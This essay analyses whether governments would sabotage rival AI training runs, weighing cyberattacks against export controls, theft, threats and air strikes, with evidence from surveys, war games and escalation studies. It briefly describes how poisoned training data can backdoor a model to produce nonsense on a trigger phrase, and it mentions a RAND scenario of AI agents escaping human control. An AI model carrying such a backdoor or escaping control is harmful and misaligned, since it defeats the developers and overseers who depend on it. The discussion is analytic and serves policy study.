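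Borghard and Lonergan think victims seldom escalate because they lack good options for doing so. To retaliate severely through cyberspace, a victim needs access to something valuable in the attacker's networks, and it may not have that access during a crisis. Even if it does, the damage may be small or brief, and using the access usually means losing it. The time needed to identify the attacker and find a new way in also gives leaders time to calm down. And leaders rarely want to respond to cyberattacks with military force. The article mentions two exceptions, an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019, but neither targeted another state.

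Most of these obstacles limit retaliation by hacking. The United States and China could also retaliate with sanctions, seizures or military force, so a shortage of good access would restrain them less than it would restrain a weaker country.

Borghard and Lonergan add that the effects of cyberattacks are often temporary and reversible. This is only partly true of an attack on a training run. The company can restore a saved copy of the model, but the saboteur has still achieved the goal of delaying it by weeks.

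### Surveys and war games

In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack happens or only how much damage it does. They compared cyberattacks with conventional and nuclear attacks that had the same effects, such as the destruction of a power plant. People were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many of the roughly 1,000 people surveyed would not support even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike.

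Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading. Nobody is sure what causes it. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways, so fear alone doesn't explain the difference. The firebreak may also have limits, since Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported retaliating in kind and became more willing to escalate as the damage and deaths increased. A spoiled training run would cause heavy financial damage but no deaths.

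Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano examined a similar question in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), using YouGov surveys of about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents considered a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. In half of the versions a cyber incident set off the crisis, and in half respondents could include cyber operations in their response. Few people in any country wanted to escalate.

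| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

The version made little difference to how many people escalated. Among Americans, the share was between 8% and 11% in all four versions. Cyber options seemed to replace some military gestures. When Americans had no cyber options, 110 chose a show of force, compared with 66 when they had cyber options.

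Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations can give states a way out of a crisis. According to a critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research was not set up to test this, so the conclusion is an extrapolation. That seems right, because the respondents made one decision and never saw how the other side reacted, and a spiral of escalation needs at least two moves. Still, if cyber incidents had provoked unusual anger, it would probably have shown up in that one decision.

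Officials, not ordinary citizens, decide whether to retaliate, so studies of officials are more useful here. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. Each involved 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. Their adversaries launched large cyberattacks, some with effects in allied countries as severe as those of a nuclear attack. None of the American teams retaliated for these attacks, although the organizers had told them who was responsible. One player explained, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

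The same players were also afraid to launch cyberattacks. In five of the six games, they did so only after conventional weapons had destroyed targets, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. They repeatedly said that a cyberattack might lead to nuclear war. The victims did little in response, which could reassure a saboteur. But if real presidents share the players' fears, the results count against the premise that leaders see hacking as the safer kind of force.

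Those fears have probably faded. The last game took place before Trump and Congress loosened the rules in 2018, and presidents have since ordered cyber operations against Iran and, it appears, Venezuela. Schneider also describes an exception among the six games, in which a team whose leader was unusually willing to take risks opened with cyberattacks on civilian and military targets and then launched a large conventional offensive. A government led by someone like that might choose sabotage early and might then escalate further.

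Players representing China were more cautious in a separate set of games. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that they preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In a related survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% wanted to go on the offensive. The players may not behave much like real Chinese leaders, and none of these games was about AI.

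### When the stakes are higher

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have so far relieved pressure between rivals, but think this depends on the situation. In quiet times, a leader who has to act can order a cyberattack instead of an air strike. In a severe crisis, the same option can make things worse, because leaders who expect a war anyway care less about restraint and may use their access to a rival's networks before they lose it. Healey and Jervis call this reversal the escalation inversion.

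They also draw a worrying conclusion from Kreps and Schneider's surveys. If Americans would shrug off a cyberattack that destroyed a power plant, a rival might decide that one is worth trying. An American president might then respond much more strongly than the surveys had led the rival to expect.

The public record may also understate how often states have retaliated for cyberattacks. Victims who retaliated secretly would look in public data as if they had done nothing, and few people inside a government know which attacks it has launched and which it has suffered. Healey and Jervis point out that some Russian or Iranian attacks may have been retaliation for covert American ones. Such exchanges evidently didn't lead to war, but they might have been less restrained than they looked.

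Rivals can frighten each other even when neither wants a fight, because the victim of an intrusion often can't tell the intruder's purpose. Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. A state that finds an intruder breaks into more of its rival's networks to protect itself, and the rival becomes more worried when it discovers this. Both states end up less secure, even though each intrusion may be a sensible precaution.

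AI could make this cycle faster and more dangerous, because governments that fear falling behind have a strong reason to spy on each other's laboratories. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders would probably expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to cost them nearly all their power. If they then found Americans in their best laboratory's network, they might mistake the intrusion for the decisive attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns that a state could strike first if it mistakes spying for preparation to attack.

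AI sabotage is also hard to rank among hostile acts. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, puts cyber operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom of the escalation ladder, alongside sanctions and spying. Operations with violent, strategic or overt effects have no settled place on it. Ruining a model's training would have virtual effects but a strategic purpose. The attacker could sincerely see it as a minor intrusion while the victim saw it as an attempt to win a war without fighting.

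The risk of escalation would be greater if the data center also ran important military systems. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how malware could spread by accident from systems that support non-nuclear operations to nuclear-related ones. A saboteur who wanted only to damage a commercial AI model might not know what else the data center ran.

Borghard and Lonergan expect the greatest danger when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, an exception to their own argument that fits AI uncomfortably well. If that side has no good way to escalate by hacking, it may turn to conventional force. They think this would be rare, because a single cyber incident seldom does enough damage to start the process.

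That would often be true of AI sabotage too. A company that could recover in a few weeks would have lost much less than its country would lose in a war, and analysts at CNAS think retaliation might stay limited. But this reassurance holds only if the sabotage achieves little. An operation that permanently put a rival out of the race would justify the rival's worst fears. The argument's third premise, that sabotage would slow an AI program enough to matter, is therefore in tension with its fourth, that sabotage would be safe.

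A government could try to escape this tension by carrying out many small operations, but their risks would add up. Suppose each one delays the rival by 2.4 weeks, as in the earlier example, and carries a 2% chance of serious retaliation. A six-month delay would take about eleven operations. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to serious retaliation is about 20% (1 − 0.98^11). The real figure would probably be higher, because a victim that had found one attack would be quicker to suspect the next. A campaign during a crisis might not look safer than an air strike, even though a single operation in a calm year does.

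Overconfidence could add to the danger. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power whose neighbor was trying to take some of its territory. Some teams had a way to disable the neighbor's nuclear command system by hacking, some learned that the neighbor could do this to them, some were in both situations, and a control group was in neither. In the first stage, the neighbor stirred up a revolt and sent security forces into the territory. In the second, it launched a wider invasion and mobilized its nuclear forces.

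No team used nuclear weapons in the first stage. In the second, 21% of the teams that could hack the neighbor but were not vulnerable themselves used them, as did 11% of the teams that could hack and were also vulnerable. No other team did, including those that were only vulnerable. Several vulnerable players said that doubts about their own weapons had made them more careful. These percentages represent fewer than a dozen teams, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. It is nearly the opposite of the usual fear that a vulnerable state will panic and strike first.

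For AI, this suggests paying at least as much attention to the attacker's confidence as to the victim's fear. A president who believed that hackers could shut down China's AI program might take more risks over Taiwan. The comparison is loose, because the game gave players a tool with a high probability of success, and nobody can promise that for an attack on an AI cluster. In an interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Schneider warned that poor analogies draw attention to worst cases or to events that are unlikely to happen.

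### When a training run fails

Suppose an American company is seven weeks into its most important training run when the model stops improving. A few chips may be making undetected arithmetic errors, last week's software update may contain a bug, or a batch of training data may be corrupt. The engineers go back to a copy saved before the trouble began and rerun the same steps on different machines. If the problem disappears, they will blame the chips, and if it returns at the same point, they will blame the data or the software. But a saboteur who understood the system could imitate any of these faults.

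Meanwhile the security team finds that someone in China has been using an engineer's account for months. This may be very weak evidence that sabotage caused the failure. Suppose the chance of sabotage was 2% before the discovery, a saboteur would certainly have left signs of an intrusion, and Chinese spies are inside half of all leading AI companies anyway. Finding the intruder then raises the chance of sabotage only to about 4% (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5)).

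Now suppose the failure comes during a crisis over Taiwan, when the president's advisers already think there is a 30% chance that China would sabotage the run. The same discovery raises their estimate to about 46%. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from what officials believed about China before anyone looked at the logs, which is why distrust matters so much in Buchanan's account.

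At 46%, the advisers might still be wrong, and the story could continue with a false accusation. Washington privately tells Beijing that it knows what happened. Chinese officials check and find that their hackers were only stealing documents. They can't prove it without revealing what the hackers took and how, so they deny everything, as a guilty government would. The president orders Cyber Command to disrupt a training run at a Chinese laboratory. Beijing sees this as an unprovoked attack on its AI industry under a made-up pretext and retaliates against two American companies. A month later, an engineer traces the original failure to the software update. By then the United States has itself become the first to sabotage a rival, and it can't admit the mistake without admitting a secret operation.

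The opposite mistake is to take sabotage for an accident. Suppose Chinese hackers did corrupt the run, but the engineers blame the software update, remove it and start again from an old copy. The company loses five weeks and tells nobody outside. Beijing sees no reaction and concludes that sabotage is safe. Its hackers spoil two more runs over the next year before someone finds their code on a storage server.

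The government now has to respond to a year-long campaign instead of one incident, and its officials re-examine every unexplained failure at American laboratories. Some of those failures were ordinary bugs but now look like attacks, so the missed attack can lead to false accusations later. In the meantime, both sides misunderstand the situation, since China thinks the United States has tolerated something that the United States doesn't know about. Under persistent engagement, rivals are supposed to learn tacit limits from each other's behavior, but they can't if one of them doesn't know that anything has happened.

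In calm times, missing an attack seems the more likely error, partly because uncertainty makes people less willing to retaliate. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 2,025 people pairs of attack scenarios. The government's confidence about who was responsible differed within each pair, for example 70% for China in one scenario and 40% for Britain in the other. Support for retaliation fell as confidence fell. The example also shows how hard it is to separate evidence from suspicion, since most Americans would suspect China more readily than Britain.

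In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a damaging AI-driven cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. Their responses depended on whom they blamed. That was sensible, because officials who blamed a foreign government might threaten it, while officials who blamed AI agents that had escaped human control might need that government's help. A failed training run could raise a similar question, since the cause might be sabotage or the AI tools that the company uses to manage its own systems.

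Even if the United States could confidently attribute an attack, it might not know how to respond. Harding and Dickson ran war games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States and concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that American policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. A saboteur in Beijing would therefore have to guess at a response that Washington had not yet worked out.

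### Secrecy and deterrence

Hiding an attack makes retaliation less likely, but an attack that looks like a bug won't deter the rival. To deter the rival, the saboteur has to let it know that someone caused the failure and could do it again. The rival then has a reason to search its networks, and perhaps to retaliate.

MAIM depends on threats that announce a capability in advance, and these have a similar drawback. A country can test a missile publicly and still have others to use, but if it shows a rival how it could shut down a data center, the rival fixes the vulnerability. If it gives no details, the rival may not believe the threat.

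In June 2019, American officials told *The New York Times* that the United States had put malicious code into Russia's power grid. Jensen and Valeriano describe this as an attempt to deter Russian interference. The disclosure gave Russian engineers reason to search for the code, though it didn't identify the affected systems. A saboteur could make a more convincing threat by revealing one point of access and hinting at others. The victim would have to wonder how many remained, but would also learn something about how the attackers worked.

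*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) observes deterrence in a game called Tantalus, using results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Players first chose an action, then received threats from other players, and could then change their minds before the action took place. This revealed attacks that a threat had stopped, which are almost impossible to identify in real life.

In the game, threats of cyber punishment changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did. This weakens the case for holding back a rival's AI program by threatening to hack it, though almost any threat would look weak beside a nuclear one. The game did not show whether cyber threats work well enough to stop a rival that thinks its survival depends on building a powerful model.

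Other results suggest that potential victims can deter cyberattacks. Players planning a cyberattack were just as likely to back down when threatened as players planning a conventional attack, whatever form the punishment took. Yet players seldom made such threats against possible cyberattacks, apparently because they assumed that hacking was inevitable. Booth and Reddie think governments are neglecting an effective deterrent. If the United States and China each said clearly that they would use non-cyber means to punish sabotage of their AI programs, leaders might stop seeing a cyberattack as the safe option. The White House took a step in this direction in March 2026 when it said it would not confine its responses to cyberspace, though its statement doesn't mention training runs.

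Such a threat still requires the victim to notice the sabotage and identify the saboteur, so it would deter obvious attacks more than subtle ones and could even push attackers toward quieter methods. It would also be awkward for a government that wanted to keep the option of sabotage for itself. Schneider notes that American strategy needs adversaries to believe that US cyber operations are too minor for violent retaliation, but that a strategic cyberattack on the United States would bring severe punishment. For AI, Washington would have to convince Beijing that sabotaging a training run in Virginia is far more serious than sabotaging one in Hangzhou.

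## Which preventive step would come first?

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department sought to hold back Chinese AI without hacking, by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in such technologies the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The step was purely preventive, since China was not about to attack anyone with those chips.

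The argument's fifth premise is that no other preventive step would come before cyber sabotage. But the United States has already taken another step, denying its rival chips. A narrower version of the premise could still hold. If a government denied its rival chips for years, decided that this was failing, and only then looked for a way to do damage, cyber sabotage could be its first choice.

### Withholding chips and materials

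A government can impose export controls quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department write these rules without a vote in Congress, and the department put its main October 2022 rules into effect within two weeks. Few cyber commands could break into an unfamiliar data center that fast.

Controls are also expensive, and a government can't deny imposing them. In 2025 Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after Washington restricted a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. China retaliated with controls on materials that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. In October 2025 it announced that it would decide case by case whether to approve exports of rare earths used in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses, then suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce. Beijing also chose an economic measure, though it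 probably wanted leverage in the trade talks more than a slower American AI industry.

A lasting shortage of chips can delay a program much more than a single outage. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips would normally double every year. Controls that permanently halved the stock would leave the country one doubling, or a year, behind in computing power. If smugglers replaced a third of the missing chips, the country would have two-thirds of its normal stock and would be about seven months behind (log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 years). The six-week outage in the earlier example delayed the program by only 2.4 weeks.

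The real controls seem to have had a smaller effect on Chinese models than this arithmetic suggests. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Yet in late summer 2026 the American lead in the most advanced models was still only months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Smuggling, distillation and better training methods have probably made up for much of the chip shortage.

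Export controls can also be tightened or loosened, so a president worried about a rival's AI program could tighten them before resorting to sabotage. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers. A government that permits such sales can stop them within days, and it would look strange to sabotage a training run while still licensing the chips for the next one. But intelligence agencies and commerce officials don't always coordinate, and a president might want to use sabotage and tighter controls at the same time.

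### Stealing, waiting and threatening

A state that has fallen behind may gain more by copying its rival than by damaging it. If hackers stole the weights of the leading model and their government had enough chips to run it, most of the gap would close at once. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He thinks China's record of alleged theft would justify this, but concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to steal technology.

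Theft doesn't slow the victim, but it can make sabotage less likely, since a government that has its rival's model has less to fear from the rival and would not want to lose its access. The leading state gains much less from theft. It might learn how close the rival is, but it would have to slow the rival by other means.

Spying of this kind predates the present race. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters years before Huawei became China's main designer of AI chips. Pre-positioning takes more work than ordinary spying because the hackers have to maintain access for years, and it doesn't delay a rival's program until someone uses that access. China has done it in American utilities, but neither country has publicly accused the other of doing it in an AI training cluster.

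A government could also threaten sabotage before attempting it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's creators, argues that if Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bidding for total dominance is the real coercion, and that a threat to stop it can be proportionate self-defense. Their answer assumes that the rival is bidding for dominance, which outsiders might be unable to establish when the project is a company's next commercial model.

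Threats and talks can buy a lot of time if the other side agrees to a bargain. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon while pressing for sanctions. The two countries then reached an agreement that froze plutonium production there for eight years, although North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. An AI freeze would be harder to verify, and the United States and China have barely started talking about one. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

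### Hackers, agents and bombs

A government that wants to do damage can send code, people or missiles. Research suggests that one way to use code, poisoning a model's training data, takes little effort. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites experiments in which corrupting a language model took a nearly constant number of bad training samples, however large the training set was. A saboteur would therefore not have to poison much more data as models grew. However, the best-known of these experiments trained fairly small models to produce nonsense when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Making a model worse at everything without its developer noticing is much harder.

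Physical sabotage can be cheap and deniable too. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centers as increasingly valuable targets for saboteurs as federal agencies and infrastructure operators come to depend on AI. Attackers might not have to enter the building. In April 2013, gunmen shot at 17 transformers in a substation near San Jose that helps supply Silicon Valley, causing about $15 million of damage. The police never caught them. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month.

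States with good hackers still use human agents for sabotage. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Europe, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, which had apparently recruited the couriers online. A state could sabotage the power supply of an American AI company in a similar way. The United States would find this much harder in China, where the authorities reportedly killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. Physical sabotage could plausibly come first in a Chinese campaign, but an American president would probably consider hacking easier.

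Stokes goes further. He wants Washington to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures to prevent China from building AGI, including air strikes on data centers. At an event in September 2026, he said the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He writes that conventional bombs could destroy data centers, but that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

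Press coverage focused on military strikes. Wilkins (2026) put them in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, although CNAS formally recommends holding an exercise on when and how to intervene. CNAS also gives two reasons for patience. AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is of Silicon Valley's, and a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not work. If CNAS is right, a government would have time to see whether a rival's AGI was changing the balance of power before deciding to strike.

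William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how China might someday use them would be the height of recklessness and could start a war between nuclear powers. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), takes its headline from that criticism and accuses CNAS of using a technology that doesn't exist yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the overseas Chinese site 华侨网, accepts that a think tank does not speak for Washington but argues that discussing strikes openly poisons the atmosphere.

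The longer article condemns threats of strikes and espionage but does not comment on the cyber measures on the same list. One article is weak evidence, but the omission is consistent with the surveys in which people found cyberattacks less provocative than bombs.

### Comparing the options

The table gives rough judgments about each option. The approvals are American, since China publishes no comparable rules.

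| Step | Main cost to the state acting | Likely delay to the rival | Deniable? | Approval needed | Already happening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Lost sales, economic retaliation | Possibly months, but disputed | No | Commerce Department, following White House policy | Yes, since 2022 |
| Espionage and theft | Skilled staff, some diplomatic risk | None | Usually | Intelligence agencies, under standing rules | Yes |
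| Pre-positioning | Years of work to keep access | None until used | Usually | Defense secretary or intelligence chiefs | Yes in utilities, no public case in AI clusters |
| Threats and talks | Credibility, concessions | None unless the rival agrees | No | President | Talks since May 2026 |
| Cyber sabotage | Preparation, lost access, some risk of retaliation | Probably weeks | Often | President in practice | No public case |
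| Physical sabotage | Risk to agents, higher risk of retaliation | Weeks to months at one site | Sometimes | Presidential finding | No public case by a state against an AI program |
| Air strikes | Possible war | Months at each site | No | President | Only against cloud sites in wartime |

If "first step" means any attempt to deny a rival something it needs for AI, the United States took it in 2022 with export controls. China followed with restrictions on materials, though mainly as retaliation. Cyber sabotage can't come first under this definition, because the contest is already in its fifth year.

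If a "preventive step" means any hostile intrusion, espionage would come first, followed closely by pre-positioning. Cyber organizations would then have acted first, by spying on companies like Huawei before anyone was racing toward AGI. That spying provides almost no evidence about whether they would choose to ruin a training run.

The claim that cyber sabotage would come first looks strongest if the first step has to be an act meant to cause damage. In peacetime, cyber sabotage has an advantage over bombing because it is deniable and unlikely to kill anyone. Its advantage over arson or a rifle attack on a substation is smaller and depends on whether the saboteur has better access through networks or through people. In wartime, a government loses most of its reasons to hide its involvement.

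### Drones over the Gulf

A state has already openly attacked commercial data centers. The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iranian drone swarms hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon had told customers to move their data elsewhere and had given no date for finishing repairs.

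The first drones may not have caused all of that delay. In July, Iran said it had hit Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Even so, an outage of more than six months is within the range Gladstone AI thought a cheap attack on a large data center could cause, and is much longer than a company would need to restore software after most cyberattacks.

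The strikes also permanently destroyed customer data in both countries, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones," each with its own buildings and power, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* explains that this protection is limited when an attack destroys several sites in one region. An AI company that kept every saved copy of a model in one region would face the same danger, and could avoid it by storing copies in another country.

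Fear may slow AI development in the Gulf as much as the damage does. The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt complex with OpenAI as its first tenant, but OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September. The report carried by MSN describes the deal as apparently stalled but does not establish that the drones were the reason. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that cheap energy still attracts investors to the region. The Emirates are considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

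The Gulf strikes are still not a case of open force coming first in an AI race. Iran was already under attack and was hitting back at American interests within reach. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and Iran was not trying to stop the Emirates from building AGI. The strikes fit a broader warning in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that adversaries may target data centers to harm a rival.

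The strikes do show that a state with experienced hackers chose drones once it no longer had to worry about starting a war. Drones of the type Iran uses cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, and they don't need two years of access to a network. The Modern War Institute article points out that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them. American sites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia don't have that protection, and bombing one would be less provocative than bombing one in Virginia.

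### Would a government attack at all?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash use a framework of variables that affect the risk to examine three ways in which fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. They expect most governments to hold back from war and judge its probability low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

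They build on a long literature about preventive war. James Fearon argued in 1995 that a declining state may attack because its rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later added that the expected shift in power has to be larger than the cost of the war for an attack to make sense, and that uncertainty about what the rival is building can lead to mistaken attacks. In a 2010 study of attacks on nuclear programs, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. An American leader could conclude that all three conditions apply to China, though the two countries fought in Korea more than seventy years ago.

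An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of war can be low while the risk of sabotage is higher. Suppose losing the AI race would do a country 100 points of harm, and its leader sees a 30% chance that the rival's program will lead to that. Air strikes would halve the chance, which is worth 15 points (0.3 × 0.5 × 100). But they also carry a 30% chance of a war that does 100 points of harm, or 30 points on average, so the leader rejects them. Cyber sabotage would reduce the chance of losing by only a twentieth, which is worth 1.5 points. But its expected harm is only 0.6 points, from a 2% chance of retaliation that does 30 points of harm, so a leader who weighs only these averages would choose it.

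The result changes if the leader becomes more certain of losing the race. With the same numbers, sabotage is worth doing once the chance of losing passes 12%, but above about 65% air strikes look better, because the leader cares more about stopping the program than about avoiding a war. Open force could therefore come first when the threat seems greatest, as it did when Israel bombed Syria's reactor.

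This reasoning could also explain the finding about monopolies. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, so it would be less uncertain about what a rival could do with it. It might also have new weapons or defenses that reduced its own losses from an attack. A state trying to stop a rival's first AGI would have neither advantage. The leader, perhaps the United States, might therefore be a more dangerous attacker than the desperate laggard described in most discussions of sabotage.

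Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage by the laggard. Root (2026) reaches a similar result with game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's first model, the United States and China play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does. For example, each country might score 3 if neither sabotages and 2 if both do, while if only one sabotages, it scores 4 and its victim scores 1. Both countries therefore choose sabotage, even though each would score higher if neither did.

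That outcome follows from the choice of game. If sabotage gained the countries only 0.2 points and discovery lost them a full point, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Such payoffs are realistic because hackers could probably cause only modest delays. In Root's later models, adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, since players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation. Adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, could create conditions for cooperation.

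Exercises with people give some evidence about which beliefs matter. In RAND's *Day After AGI* series, participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's senior security advisers, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND had run these two-hour exercises 52 times with nine scenarios. Girven's account for RAND lists Cyber Surprise among the scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with more aggressive advice in the Two Moonshots scenario. The belief may have produced the advice, or naturally aggressive people may accept the belief more easily. Either way, a president whose advisers think the first country to reach AGI wins everything will hear more proposals for action.

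Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks a decisive moment is near. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who hold those views have little reason to take any of the riskier steps.

### Riding out a rival's lead

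A government can also decide not to stop its rival. Frelinger and Mueller base their version of this strategy, AGI Rideout, on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and develop ways to counter any AI-enabled weapons an adversary built. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country gets ahead and to keep options open afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

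Mazarr's alternative to MAIM adds a formal commitment by Washington and Beijing not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Each would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a surprise attack, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's program.

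A promise not to sabotage would be hard to verify, since this kind of sabotage looks like a software bug. Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI, and getting it could mean breaking into the laboratories that Washington had promised to leave alone. Resilience measures such as backups and spare power protect a company whether or not the rival keeps its word. They also make sabotage less tempting by reducing what it can achieve.

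The United States once decided against attacking China to prevent a feared breakthrough. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes and landing sabotage teams, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first weapon the next month. They might have chosen differently if they had expected the bomb to give China lasting dominance over the United States.

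Frelinger and Mueller's strategy depends on the same judgment. Waiting out a rival's lead makes sense if the follower can catch up or defend itself, but it would be a terrible choice if the rival could use a few months' advantage to disarm everyone else. Policymakers would have to decide which was true before they had seen an AGI in use.

### What an eager cyber command adds

A president could choose hacking over bombs without any prompting from a cyber command, because hacking costs less and is easier to deny. President Bush did so with Iran before Cyber Command existed. A bias toward action is therefore not needed to explain why sabotage would come before air strikes. Such a bias also gives little reason to expect sabotage before export controls, because a different department handles those and the United States has used them for years.

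An eager command would raise the chance of sabotage more by preparing plans than by arguing for them. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 20% chance that a workable plan against the rival's AI program is ready, and a 25% chance that a president would approve it. The chance of sabotage is then 5%. If routine planning raises the chance of having a plan ready to 60%, the chance of sabotage rises to 15%. If the command instead only argues more persuasively, raising the chance of approval to 30%, the chance of sabotage rises to 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why planning and budgets may matter more than how aggressive a general sounds.

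Deniability can also count against sabotage. A president who wants voters, allies or Congress to see a firm response to Chinese AI gets no credit for a secret operation that looks like a bug. Tighter chip rules are public and can become part of a negotiation. If the main pressure on the president is political, sabotage may be the wrong kind of action, even if hackers are ready to carry it out.

Overconfidence in the command might have the largest effect on the order of steps. In the earlier example, sabotage reduced the chance of losing the race by a twentieth, and a leader who put that chance above about 65% preferred air strikes. If the command convinced the leader that sabotage would reduce it by a fifth, the leader would consider sabotage worthwhile once the chance of losing reached 3%, and would prefer it to air strikes until that chance reached about 98%. An overconfident command would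 make sabotage more likely and could postpone a bombing. But the operation would still gain only the smaller delay, and the leader might discover this when the rival's program was closer to completion and fewer hidden footholds remained.
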